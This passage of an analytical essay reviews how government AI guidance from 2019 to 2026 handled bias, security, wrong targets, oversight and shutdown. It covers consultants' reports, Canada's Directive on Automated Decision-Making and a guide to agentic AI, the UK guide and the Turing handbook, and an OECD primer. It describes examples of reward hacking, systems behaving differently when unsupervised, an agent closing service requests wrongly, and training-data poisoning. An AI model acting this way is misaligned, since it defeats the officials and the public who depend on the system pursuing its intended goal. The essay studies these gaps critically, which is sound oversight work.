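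*More Than Meets AI*, which the Partnership and the IBM Center published in February 2019, is about work and skills. It takes its figures for how federal employees spend their time from Viechnicki and Eggers, and estimates that about 130,000 federal employees were in occupations that AI was likely to affect. Its main example of error is a recruitment system that learns from past applications. If most applicants have been men, the system may treat being male as a requirement. Its remedy is to have employees with enough training to spot the bias, find its cause and correct it.

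This amounts to a form of human oversight, because the authors wanted staff to be able to judge whether an AI system had reached the right conclusion and to explain it to someone whose application had failed. But one interviewee, Jeff Neal of the consultancy ICF, gave a reason to doubt that staff were ready. He cited a 2018 study in which many federal managers said that their agencies had not trained them on technology they had bought, and he said that training was less appealing than new technology.

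*More Than Meets AI Part II*, which the two organisations published in July 2019, covers risks related to bias, security, transparency, employees' knowledge, and budget and procurement rules. Its remedies are more specific than Deloitte's. It recommends that agencies hire people who can find errors in data, fund research on systems that can explain their results, train staff continuously, and test products on a small scale before buying them in full. Trial purchases and staged contracts also make it cheaper to abandon a system that works badly, although the report recommends them as a way to buy faster.

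In one passage, the Partnership and the IBM Center come close to describing misalignment. They warn that a machine by itself "could forge ahead" and produce results that are biased or inconsistent with an organisation's values. They want people trained in data analysis to compare its output with those values. David Bray, who led a coalition on the social effects of the internet, told them that a human in the loop could see whether the output "resonates with what we as a society are comfortable with". This is hard because the reviewer needs to know what the values imply in a particular case. The report relies on training to provide that knowledge, but it gives the reviewer no authority to overrule the machine.

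Its advice on security is the most concrete part. Attackers might corrupt the data that a system learns from, or extract personal information from it. Jason Matheny, by then director of CSET, told the organisers that "the science of measuring AI security doesn't exist". Observers with technical backgrounds suggested two protections:

- assigning people to monitor AI systems for attacks and for the integrity of their workings
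- enlisting employees to attack the systems deliberately, so that the agency finds the weaknesses and repairs them first.

Both measures would also help with problems that hackers don't cause. Someone who monitors a fraud-detection system for tampering may notice that it has begun to flag the wrong people even though nobody has tampered with it. Employees who attack a system could also look for reward hacking. But the report proposes these measures only for outside threats. Even Matheny, who had helped to lead the 2016 research plan, which discussed misspecified goals, speaks only about security here.

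The report's example of failure is the Houston school district, which used a private company's algorithm from 2011 to 2015 to evaluate teachers and sometimes to decide whose contracts to end. According to court filings, dozens of teachers lost their jobs because of these evaluations. The company would not reveal its formula, the teachers' union sued, and the district agreed to stop using the tool. The Partnership and the IBM Center rightly treat the affair as a failure of transparency. But the algorithm relied partly on students' performance, and a teacher who understood the formula perfectly could still object that it did not measure good teaching. Publishing the formula would have helped teachers make that argument but would not have settled whether they were right. The case also shows that when nobody has planned how to stop a system, stopping it can take a lawsuit.

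### A supplier that wrote about reward hacking

Faculty, a British AI firm, published two blog posts on AI safety in 2019. One of them, *What is AI Safety?* (March 2019), divided the subject by whether a system learns on its own or stays under human control, and by whether its designers mean well. For systems that learn on their own, it listed reward hacking, unsafe exploration and harmful side effects. It also described two mostly unsolved problems close to loss of control: interrupting a system can change what it learns, and a system may act differently when no supervisor is present.

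The second post, Faculty's *The dangers of reinforcement learning in the real world* (2019), explains the problem with a household robot that makes coffee. The designer rewards it for each step, from switching on the machine to delivering the cup, and deducts a little for every second that passes. This time penalty gives the robot an incentive to run over the pets on its way. The robot might also learn to switch the machine off and on again because this brings more reward than delivering coffee. In an example closer to public services, a program that schedules hospital appointments might try out a more efficient timetable and cause more cases of a disease to go undetected.

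These posts were also advertising. The March post ends by inviting readers who are investing in AI to contact Faculty's team, and both promote a safer reinforcement learning method the company had developed. Neither names a government client. They are evidence that a supplier understood these ideas in 2019, but not that it passed them on to any public body.

Even a client who read these reports closely might have missed the health software's use of cost as a proxy. Faculty discussed wrong goals only for systems that learn on their own. For human-controlled systems, which include models that developers train once and then leave unchanged, it listed poor performance on unfamiliar data, bias from the data or the choice of inputs, leaks of private information, and results that nobody can explain. It did not list the choice of what to predict. The health software was a human-controlled system,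 as were most of the systems US agencies were running.

### Why the reports left control out

Commercial interest is an obvious explanation. Both Deloitte reports include a notice for Cognitive Advantage, a set of the firm's products "tailored to the federal government", and end with its consultants' contact details. According to the foreword to the February 2019 report, AI's opportunities "far outweigh the challenges". In July, Joshua Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US military, told the same organisers that going too slowly was usually a greater risk than having some projects fail. Anyone who makes money when agencies adopt AI has reason to publish such remarks, and to favour a 30 per cent saving over a 2 per cent one.

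But firms can also make money from risk. KPMG (2019) and IBM sold a service called "AI in Control", which they said would manage risks of "integrity, explainability, fairness, and resilience" and which included reviews of clients' data and systems. Faculty wrote about reward hacking, for which it had a remedy to promote. Commercial interest therefore seems to have influenced which risks the firms discussed more than whether they discussed risk at all. They wrote most about dangers for which they could offer a product or a training course.

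The other explanation is that their clients were buying limited systems. Eggers and colleagues describe an immigration chatbot that answered almost half a million questions a month, and a help desk in North Carolina where 80 to 90 per cent of requests were for new passwords. Running systems like these does not require research on containment. This explains well why the reports leave out superintelligence, and it makes the omission reasonable in a buyer's guide.

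Deloitte's list of suitable uses includes medical diagnosis, crime prediction, criminal investigation and autonomous drones. On cybersecurity, Eggers and colleagues suggest that the best defence may be a learning system that responds to threats "in an unpredictable way". They presumably meant unpredictable to attackers, but such a system may also be unpredictable to its owners, and they don't explain how the owners would keep control of it. The reoffending program and the Houston algorithm did harm even though they were limited systems with no unusual autonomy.

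Only the July 2019 report gives a reason for narrowing the subject. The Partnership and the IBM Center explain that most participants found AI ethics broad and hard to define, so the report keeps to topics relevant to agencies, such as bias, security and explainability. That focus is sensible for busy officials, but the choice of a prediction target was just as relevant to agencies and no harder to explain. Consultants who already reviewed their clients' data could also have charged for advice on what a model should predict.

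## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2019

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is binding on federal departments, unlike the advice from consultants and think tanks, which officials could ignore. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It was issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how departments manage their money, staff and technology. Before a department uses a system, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines what the department must do.

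The questionnaire came partly from worry about public trust. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper that proposed it, cited an Ipsos poll in which only 30 per cent of Canadians accepted the use of algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance. It argued that even the most advanced technology fails if people do not trust it. The Directive reflects the same concern, and much of it is about telling people that a machine was involved and explaining what it did.

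### Which systems it covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which includes the edits from a first review, applies to any system used to "recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests, such as a ruling on a permit or benefit. Because recommendations count, a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign whatever the system proposes. The directive covers any type of technology, including both fixed sets of rules and neural networks.

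The 2019 version applied only to services for outside clients, and only to systems in actual use that a department had developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It excluded national security systems.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, gives examples of software that the Directive does and does not cover. The Directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-derived criteria, but not software that sorts them by age and province under the terms of a law, because applying such terms takes no judgement. It also covers a tool that only summarises a client's file for the officer deciding on it. By the guide's count, the Directive applies to about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is not among them, because of the law that governs it.

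### From answers to a score

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to reduce the risk. In a hypothetical example, a department wants a machine-learning model to sort benefit applications, sending the simple ones for quick approval and the rest to officers. The maximum scores in the table are the government's, while the scores for the example are invented.

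| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit-sorting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The project scores fairly high because it serves people on low incomes. The algorithm also scores fairly high because its outputs are hard to explain, as do the data because they are personal. The total of 96 is 57 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III (51 to 75 per cent), where a person must make the final decision. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II covers 26 to 50, and Level IV covers 76 and above.

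The mitigation questions can change this result. They are worth up to 77 points and cover measures such as consultations, audit trails, an appeals process and privacy safeguards. A department that earns at least 62 of those points, or 80 per cent, may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The score in the example then falls from 96 to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum. This puts it at Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

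Any project with a risk score between 51 and 58 per cent can drop a level in this way. The deduction makes some sense, since a good appeals process reduces the harm from a wrong refusal. But a department can earn many of the points through privacy measures and consultation, neither of which would catch a wrong refusal as an officer might.

The instructions also tell officials to select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has never checked for a problem can therefore score lower than one that has checked and found it. Officials must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they should know more, but the incentive is still poor.

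One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning triage system for managing the Employment Insurance workload. The system had a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I, the lowest impact level. The department therefore did not have to tell claimants that the system existed or have an outside expert review it.

### What each level requires

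The table summarises the 2021 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Peer review | None | One source | One source | Two sources |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published account of how the system works | As Level III |
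| Explanation | Of common results | With every refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | Person must make it | Person must make it |
| Backup if the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

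At every level, departments must test their data for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule, tell clients how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives.

The directive's peer review requirement is less demanding than it sounds. The reviewer can be an academic, a government expert or a vendor under contract, and the 2021 text let a department publish the system's specifications in a journal instead. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that experts must hold the appropriate security clearance or be able to obtain it.

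The definitions of the levels refer only to effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and to how long those effects last. The score also counts other factors. Officials describe the system's capabilities, and whether it will keep learning as people use it, in the sections on the system and the algorithm. Together these carry 32 of the 169 points, so autonomy has only a small effect on the score. Data carry 55 points, slightly more than impact. A project with full marks for impact and decision would have only 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would need 26 more from other sections to reach Level III. Few projects with such serious effects would score so little elsewhere, but the rule on human decisions still depends on a total in which the effect on people accounts for a minority of the points.

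### Goals, oversight and stopping

The 2021 text does not mention loss of control or systems whose goals differ from those of their users. Its closest provision is the duty to monitor systems "to safeguard against unintentional outcomes". This would cover a system that pursued the wrong goal, but only if somebody noticed the results.

The directive does not describe specification failure either. A department running something like the American health software, which used cost as a proxy for illness, might still have caught the fault. To report honestly on whether the system met the programme's objectives, it would have had to compare the patients the software chose with the sickest patients. But the directive does not tell officials to question what a model predicts. In 2024 the Treasury Board's staff drafted a new question on whether the variables behind a system's decisions could be proxies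 for protected characteristics. This is a useful check on a model's inputs, but the health software's fault was in the outcome it predicted.

The Directive is far more specific about human oversight than the consultants' reports. At Levels III and IV, it requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a human with authority over the final decision. Employees must have enough training to review, explain and oversee the system. The Directive does not specify how long an officer should spend on a case or how a department would know that its officers were exercising their own judgment. The public-policy scholar Ben Green has criticised such rules for assuming that people can do the checking they require.

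The directive requires contingency plans at Levels III and IV, but only for when a system is unavailable. No clause requires a way to stop a running system that is doing harm. The contingency requirement helps indirectly, because a department with a backup can switch the main system off and keep working. In 2024 the staff proposed deleting the contingency clause on the grounds that the government's security policy already covered continuity.

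### Reviews and compliance

The Directive originally called for a review every six months. That would have meant eight by April 2023, but the government had completed three. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed a review every two years, and the government adopted that schedule.

The third review brought the most criticism of the Directive's scope, much of it from inside government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which gave the views of staff rather than the government, identified serious gaps. One was the omission of internal services, so a tool that screened applicants for public-service jobs could escape the rules altogether. The Secretariat proposed clarifying that the Directive covers systems that make assessments related to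 a decision.

The government addressed both points in April 2023, when its chief information officer announced the changes in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's amended *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* no longer applies only to external services, and it covers any "related assessment" as well as the decision itself. It also requires departments to test the model for bias as well as the data, and to publish their peer reviews or a summary. The rule on who makes the final decision did not change.

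Compliance was harder to fix. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* pointed out that the questionnaire relies on self-assessment, and the official responsible for it usually wants the system for their own programme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed in part to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that verification had been weak. Secretariat staff proposed that the responsible official send them a summary before launch of how the system met the requirements, and that the staff publish an annual digest. This would give outsiders more information, but the official's signed summary would still be a self-assessment.

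More promisingly, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that people be able to override a system at every level, and that departments be required to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use them to correct faults. A record of overrides could help show whether officers ever disagree with the system. Staff also proposed naming unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted crime score.

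The government finished the fourth review and published its updates in June 2025, according to slides posted by NAPPO, the North American plant protection body. It seems to have adopted at least part of the draft, since the current assessment tool refers to a second reporting clause and requires departments to approve their assessments as well as update them. The Button Newsletter, from a consultancy, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. It also reports that the government planned to cut roughly 40,000 public-service positions while the Directive required people to review systems and make final decisions.

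It is hard to tell how many systems have gone through the process. Departments must publish their assessments on a government portal, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 overview gives no total. The secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes a public register of where and how federal institutions use AI. Comparing the register with the portal would be a reasonable test of compliance.

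### Systems that act in sequence

The Canadian government's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. The guide tells officials to find out whether the Directive applies before they use an agent. The Directive will often apply. It covers systems that make one decision in a series, so it covers an agent that checks whether benefit applications are complete, fetches the relevant files and passes doubtful cases to an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision.

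The rule on final decisions protects the applicant less well here. If the agent wrongly marks an application as incomplete and asks for more documents, the applicant may give up before any officer sees the file. The intervention points required at Levels III and IV could catch this error, but the department chooses where to put them. The guide instead attaches human review to actions. A person should confirm any step that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the step is trivial to reverse.

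Other agents may fall outside the Directive because they make no administrative decision. In one of the guide's examples, an agent drafts replies to requests for service. During a surge, it starts closing requests because certain replies automatically mark them as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service, although nobody has ruled on their rights. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to change a request's status, pausing it automatically if it tries, and giving employees a stop button and a tested way to reopen requests.

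The guide also covers most of what the 2021 text leaves out. It warns of "misaligned task execution", in which a system may "optimize for the wrong objective" or take shortcuts even when its instructions seem clear. It calls for a "kill switch" outside the agent, a log that the agent cannot alter, and a plan for dealing with fatigue among the people who check its work. It recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand for comparison, and warns that employees who hand over too many decisions may lose the skill to notice mistakes.

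However, these measures are for agents. The guide recommends an off switch even for an agent that schedules meetings, but the 2021 and 2023 versions of the Directive and the 2024 draft do not require one for an ordinary model that ranks benefit claims.

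## The UK guide of 2019 and the Turing Institute handbook behind it

The UK guide was advice that departments did not have to follow, unlike Canada's Directive. The Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, two units of central government, published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* on 10 June 2019. Between November 2018 and April 2019 they had reviewed where AI could help, and found that leaders needed a better grasp of the technology and its limits and that the teams building services needed more specific guidance. Three ministers signed the foreword, which described maximising the benefits of AI as a priority for government.

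The two units worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, on ethics and safety. Its ethics fellow, David Leslie, wrote a handbook, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), which runs to 73 pages before the acknowledgements and bibliography. Officials summarised it in six pages of their own guide and told readers to consult the full handbook when putting the recommendations into practice. What readers learned about control therefore depended on whether they consulted the handbook.

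### Four safety objectives

Leslie discusses bias under fairness and gives safety a section of its own. He sets four objectives for a safe system:

- **Accuracy:** the model gives the right output in a high enough share of cases.
- **Reliability:** the system behaves exactly as its designers intended, and keeps to its specifications.
- **Security:** the system protects its information and keeps working for authorised users, even under attack.
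- **Robustness:** the system stays accurate and reliable in harsh conditions, which include attacks, users' mistakes and "skewed goal-execution" by a system that uses reinforcement learning.

He warns that accuracy can be the wrong measure. A model that never diagnoses a disease found in one patient in a thousand is right 99.9 per cent of the time. For rare events, he suggests checking what share of the real cases a model finds and what share of the cases it flags are real.

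The handbook's definition of reliability merges verification and validation, which the US research plan of 2016 had kept separate. The American health software therefore met only half of the definition.

Leslie then describes what can go wrong. The population may change after training, or a situation may arise that is unlike anything in the model's data. Attackers may alter the inputs or corrupt the training data. The last danger he lists is "misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour".

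### Harmful ways to earn a reward

Most of the handbook concerns supervised learning, but Leslie warns that a reinforcement learning system may settle on a course of action that is "optimal for achieving its desired objective but harmful to ...". The world is too complex for programmers to foresee every harm, and the system lacks the common sense and empathy to recognise the ones they miss.

This is the problem of the cleaning robot and the vase. The passage does not cover reward hacking, the problem in the boat race example, but Leslie's bibliography includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a post by DeepMind researchers on specification.

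He gives four existing remedies:

1. Run extensive simulations during testing, so that the team can program suitable constraints into the system.
2. Inspect and monitor the system continuously, to predict and understand its behaviour better.
3. Make the system more interpretable, so that people can assess its decisions.
4. Hard-wire mechanisms that let people override the system and shut it down.

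Simulations can reveal only the harms that the simulated world allows for, and Leslie has just explained that nobody can anticipate every harm. Override and shutdown matter most for the harms that simulations miss. Both depend on the second and third remedies, because somebody has to notice the damage before anyone can stop the system. Leslie does not say who should have the power to stop it, or how the service would continue afterwards.

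Even so, he plainly told public officials to build in an off switch, and the 2021 text of Canada's Directive contains nothing like it. The placement of the advice weakens it, because he mentions override and shutdown only as remedies for reinforcement learning. Yet he writes at the start of the safety section that every system needs "adequate mechanisms of oversight and control", and a supervised model that scores benefit claims may need an off switch just as much.

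### Whether the target fits the aim

Leslie's best advice on wrong goals is in his pages on fairness and social impact. He explains that at the start of a project the team has to turn its aim into a target variable (what the model will predict) or a measurable proxy for it. This choice can build in discrimination, so he wants technical and non-technical staff to make it together and consider how it might affect vulnerable groups.

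Leslie also provides a form, the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, for teams to complete at the outset and revisit before launch and during use. One of its first questions is whether the target variable or its proxy is "a reasonable and justifiable translation of the project's objective". A hospital that asked this about the health software would have had to consider whether next year's cost was a fair stand-in for illness. It might still have answered yes, since sicker patients generally cost more. Only someone who knew about the racial gap in spending would have seen the flaw. Leslie's process makes it more likely that such a person would speak up, because he asks teams to consult the public on projects with significant effects and to publish the assessment before launch.

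Before launch, the team must also say whether the trained model's "actual objective" is still in line with the original assessment. This is close to a question about misalignment, since the answer could be that the model pursues something other than what the team chose. The form gives no method for finding this out. But after launch, the team must compare its predictions about the system's effects with monitoring data and with reports from staff and the public, which is a practical way to catch a badly chosen target.

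One of the handbook's own examples shows how easily a doubtful proxy can be overlooked. Leslie imagines a tool that helps social workers judge which children are at risk. The target might be preventing severe mistreatment, he writes, and the proxy the removal of a child from home within a certain time. But removal is a decision by the authorities, so a model trained on it learns which families social workers have acted against and may miss children they failed to protect. Leslie concentrates on how a social worker should interpret the family's records and circumstances and doesn't challenge the proxy, though a team that used his form would have a reason to do so.

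### Automation bias

The social worker in this example carries what Leslie calls an immense burden of interpretation. He writes that people in that position may fail because they trust a system that seems objective or superior to them. He distinguishes two resulting errors: over-reliance, in which users grow complacent and miss the system's faults, and over-compliance, in which they follow its output without checking it against other information they have.

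Both can lead to "out-of-loop syndrome", in which people lose the skill to do the task themselves and can no longer respond when the system fails. An off switch is then of little use, because staff cannot take over the task.

Leslie's remedies mostly concern training and design. Staff should learn that the results are statistical and may be wrong, and trainers should avoid portraying the system as human. The screen should show how the system reached its result and how certain that result is, ideally while staff are working. He drafts a disclaimer to accompany each result, reminding staff that the result describes patterns in a population and cannot replace their own judgement of the individual. He also warns of the opposite bias, in which staff distrust a system so much that they ignore useful evidence.

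The handbook's advice goes well beyond calling for a human in the loop. It uses that phrase more broadly, to mean people who answer for each stage of a system's design and use. But a disclaimer that appears on every case is weak protection, because staff can learn to ignore it as easily as they learn to accept the system's score.

### What reached the short guide

The table compares the handbook with the print edition of *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which the government published in January 2020.

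| Subject | Handbook | Short guide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Defines each one | Names all four without defining them |
| Reinforcement learning | May earn its reward in a way that harms people | A program that teaches itself chess |
| Override and shutdown | A remedy for reinforcement learning | No mention |
| Target or proxy | Does it fairly translate the project's aim? | Does the model solve "the problem identified"? |
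| Automation bias | Explanation and remedies | No mention, though users should feel confident in challenging outputs |
| Monitoring | Throughout the system's life | Throughout the system's life |

In the handbook, Leslie wrote that a model should not include unreasonable "target variables, features, processes, or analytical structures". In the short guide, the UK government advised teams to include "reasonable features, processes, and analytical structures". This shorter version omitted the target variable, which was where the health software went wrong.

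The short guide still tells teams to check that a model achieves its purpose, but its example shows how loosely they might do so. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency used AI to give a risk score to each garage that carries out Britain's annual vehicle tests, so that its examiners could visit those most likely to be careless or fraudulent. The guide reports that the examiners' preparation time fell by half, but not whether their visits uncovered more fraud or bad testing. The random inspections in Las Vegas gave a much better measure of success.

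Chess is also an unfortunate example, because the program's goal, checkmate, is exactly what its designers want, and its moves don't affect bystanders. A reader would learn how a system can progress from random moves to sophisticated tactics, but not why the same ability might be dangerous in a hospital or a benefits office, where the goal is harder to write down.

Safety took on a different meaning in the short guide, where the purpose of safety governance is "to make sure the model shows no signs of bias or discrimination". The checks cover fairness, explainability, data ethics and privacy, and include a general instruction to see that the algorithm performs in line with "safety and ethical considerations". Bias is a serious harm, but an official who took this definition literally might approve a system that harmed every group to the same degree.

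The guide's table of project risks has six entries: bias, unlawful or unpopular use of data, weak security, poor or inaccessible data, failure to integrate the model with other systems, and no clear record of who is responsible. None of them concerns control. The closest advice is to have a process for monitoring "unexpected or biased outputs", which might alert a team to a system pursuing the wrong goal, though the team would have to work out for itself how to stop it.

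The guide also lists what AI generally cannot do:

- be imaginative
- perform well without a large quantity of relevant, good data
- infer additional context if the information is missing from the data.

This was useful advice for managers who expected too much from the technology, and the guide sensibly adds that a simpler tool may do the job better. But all three items on the list are weaknesses, and the boat-racing program went wrong because of something more like ingenuity. Officials who read the list would be prepared for systems that fail because they can do too little, but would have no reason to worry about one that is good at pursuing a badly chosen goal.

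The guide's advice on human oversight relies mainly on data protection law. If a system makes a decision without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the department must give people a simple way to have a person review and potentially change it. This protects people who know that a decision was wrong and have the energy to contest it, but it does not help officials stop a system that is making the same mistake in thousands of cases. The guide also tells readers, as for any technology project, to make sure they can change their minds later. That would keep a human in command, but the advice is too general for a team to know what to build.

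### Why the detail was lost

Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain the omission, even though the officials reduced 73 pages to six. The question about the target is a single sentence, a seventh row in the table of risks would have taken little space, and the officials found room elsewhere to recommend experience with particular programming languages and brands of software.

The two texts also had similar readers. The guide was for leaders who wanted to understand AI and for people managing projects, and Leslie also wrote for "department and delivery leads". The guide's chapter on ethics and safety was specifically for people who set governance or manage risk, the same people who would decide whether a system needed an off switch.

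Leslie's focus on supervised learning better explains the loss of the passage on reinforcement learning. He described supervised methods as more widely applied, so an editor might reasonably have cut a warning about a technique that few departments used. Cutting that passage also removed override and shutdown, because Leslie had tied them to it. But the officials still presented reinforcement learning as one of the three main kinds of widely available AI technology, so they had good reason to keep the warning. Leslie's focus also does not explain the omission of automation bias or the choice of target, both of which matter greatly in supervised learning.

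The officials almost certainly knew about the material. Leslie thanks Sébastien Krier and Jacob Beswick of the Office for Artificial Intelligence and Bethan Charnley of the Government Digital Service for helping to complete the handbook, and the short guide lists all three as members of its own team. They most likely saw the chapter as an introduction to the handbook, where anyone who needed the detail could find it. That was a reasonable plan if officials who read the chapter went on to read the handbook.

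### Evidence of use

There is little evidence of how many people read *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry called the handbook the most comprehensive guidance on the subject for the public sector to date, but this is the publisher's description of its own work and concerns scope rather than readership. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the handbook, so people outside Britain could find it.

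The firmest evidence of use came five years later. In *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute adapted the handbook's process-based governance framework for the Department for Business and Trade. The framework is a plan of who must do what at each stage of a project and how the team will record it. The department's interest shows that the framework lasted, but not that anyone used Leslie's advice on targets or shutdown.

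Officials also had many other documents to consult. The UK government's *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape* lists 11 British frameworks, codes and manuals, including one on buying AI for health care and another on AI security tools, as well as principles from the OECD and the G20. It has an entry for the short guide, with the Turing Institute among the creators, but no separate entry for the handbook. Anyone working from this list would have reached the handbook only through the guide.

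By 2021 the government itself had doubts about its advice, writing in the *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* that current guidance "can be lengthy, complex and sometimes overly abstract". The description fits the handbook, though the government did not name it. In the pages on interpretation, for instance, Leslie asks social workers to reconstruct the "concrete form of life" behind a risk score. A hurried official might well have stopped reading before reaching the useful question about proxies.

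### The procurement guidelines of 2020

In June 2020 the Office for Artificial Intelligence published the *Guidelines for AI procurement*, developed with the World Economic Forum and other parts of government. The guidelines were a good opportunity to restore the lost advice, because a contract can require a supplier to provide features that a guide can only recommend.

Some of it returned in the guidelines, which ask departments to set up oversight that allows scrutiny throughout a system's life and to keep testing the model after they have bought it. They explain that the consequences of an AI system often become evident only once it is in use. They also say departments should assess a system's likely impact, including unintended consequences, before buying it, and set points at which they decide whether to go ahead. The guidelines refer readers to Canada's Directive for examples of risk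 questionnaires and to the handbook for advice on fairness in selecting data. They also recommend Leslie's governance framework.

The guidelines do not mention override or shutdown. A department could refuse to proceed at one of its decision points, but it would have no assurance that it could quickly stop a system already in service. The guidelines do require "an easy way to report any suspected unauthorised behaviour", but this follows a warning about the misuse of AI applications, so it probably refers to the behaviour of staff, and in any case a report is only useful if somebody can act on it.

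The advice on avoiding dependence on one supplier is more helpful. Departments should prefer systems that other firms can understand and take over, and should plan for the end of the contract. The guidelines present this mainly as a way to keep suppliers competing, but it also makes a bad system easier to abandon.

The guidelines may have slightly worsened how departments set goals for AI systems. They tell departments to describe the problem and let suppliers propose the solution, which is sensible when buyers know less about the technology than sellers do, but can leave the supplier to choose the target. A hospital might ask for software to find the patients who most need extra care, and a supplier might offer a model that predicts cost. The guidelines also tell buyers to ask how a supplier selects variables and what the model's limitations are. A careful buyer could then discover that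 the model predicts cost rather than need, if they asked what it predicts as well as what data it uses.

### The automated decision-making framework of 2021

The framework that criticised earlier guidance appeared on 13 May 2021, according to the law firm DWF's summary, *UK government publishes public sector guidance on automated decision making* (2021). It has seven points, and Government Transformation's *Government AI to be more ethical, transparent & accountable* describes it as building on the short guide. Its intended readers range from operational staff to ministers, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics, transparency and accountability framework for automated decision-making*.

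The framework covered both decisions that a system made alone and those in which it assisted a person, according to SCL's *Office for AI issues Framework for Automated Decision-Making in the public sector* (2021). A decision signed by an official was therefore still within its scope, as it was under Canada's Directive.

The first point is to test a system to avoid unintended outcomes. The last point covers what happens after launch. Its main requirements, as the law firm Burges Salmon lists them in *Automated decision making by public bodies government guidance published*, are continuous monitoring, challenge from the people who use the system, and a formal review at least once a quarter. At each review, officials should examine the data and check whether the policy's intent is still the same.

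This restores some of what the short guide had lost. A team that compares a system with its policy every three months has a regular chance to notice a bad target, and staff who are expected to challenge the system may defer to it less. But a team can confirm that the intent hasn't changed without checking whether the target ever captured it. The purpose of the American health programme could have stayed the same for years while the software kept choosing the wrong patients. A system that begins refusing valid claims just after a quarterly review could also continue for almost three months, unless monitoring or a complaint leads someone to stop it sooner.

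## The OECD primer for civil servants, 2019

In November 2019, a few months after the British guide gave officials six pages on ethics and safety, the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation published *Hello, World*, a much longer introduction to AI for public servants in any country. Berryhill and colleagues explained how machines learn, surveyed what governments were doing with AI and advised officials on how to proceed. They repeated Deloitte's savings estimate and included a case study of Canada's Directive. They also wrote that an advanced AI system might have interests that differ from humanity's, but gave readers little reason to take the idea seriously.

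### Misalignment as a "supposed risk"

Berryhill and colleagues raise misalignment in the first chapter, where they compare general AI with narrow AI. They call it "a supposed risk or dilemma" that popular media often dramatise. They describe it as "the belief that" a general AI's interests may not align with humanity's and that it may ultimately challenge people. They then say such stories may lead the public to mistrust AI. They add that researchers have mixed opinions about how likely the scenario is, but cite nobody.

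This is a fair short description of misalignment. However, the primer presents misalignment as something people believe in because of films, and the only resulting harm it mentions is mistrust, which a department might try to fix with better publicity. It also links misalignment only to general AI, although the boat-racing program could only play one game and still pursued something its designers did not want.

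The authors then write that general AI remains, for the time being, "in the realm of science fiction". Two sentences later, they report that many AI researchers saw a 50 per cent likelihood of AI outperforming people at all tasks within about 45 years, though others thought it might never happen. Both statements can be true, but 45 years is about the length of a civil servant's career, and governments plan pensions over longer periods than that. A system could also become hard to control long before it outperformed people at all tasks, if it was good enough at a few, such as breaking into computers.

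The comparison ends with advice that fits the survey better. The authors think it worthwhile to prepare strategies for general AI and to study its possible risks, "in case they ever arise". They quote Amara's law in support, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The advice is sensible but easy to miss. The executive summary mentions neither general AI nor misalignment, and the last chapter ends with a framework for an AI strategy, the part a busy official would be most likely to copy, that has no entry for studying these risks.

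### What changed after the consultation

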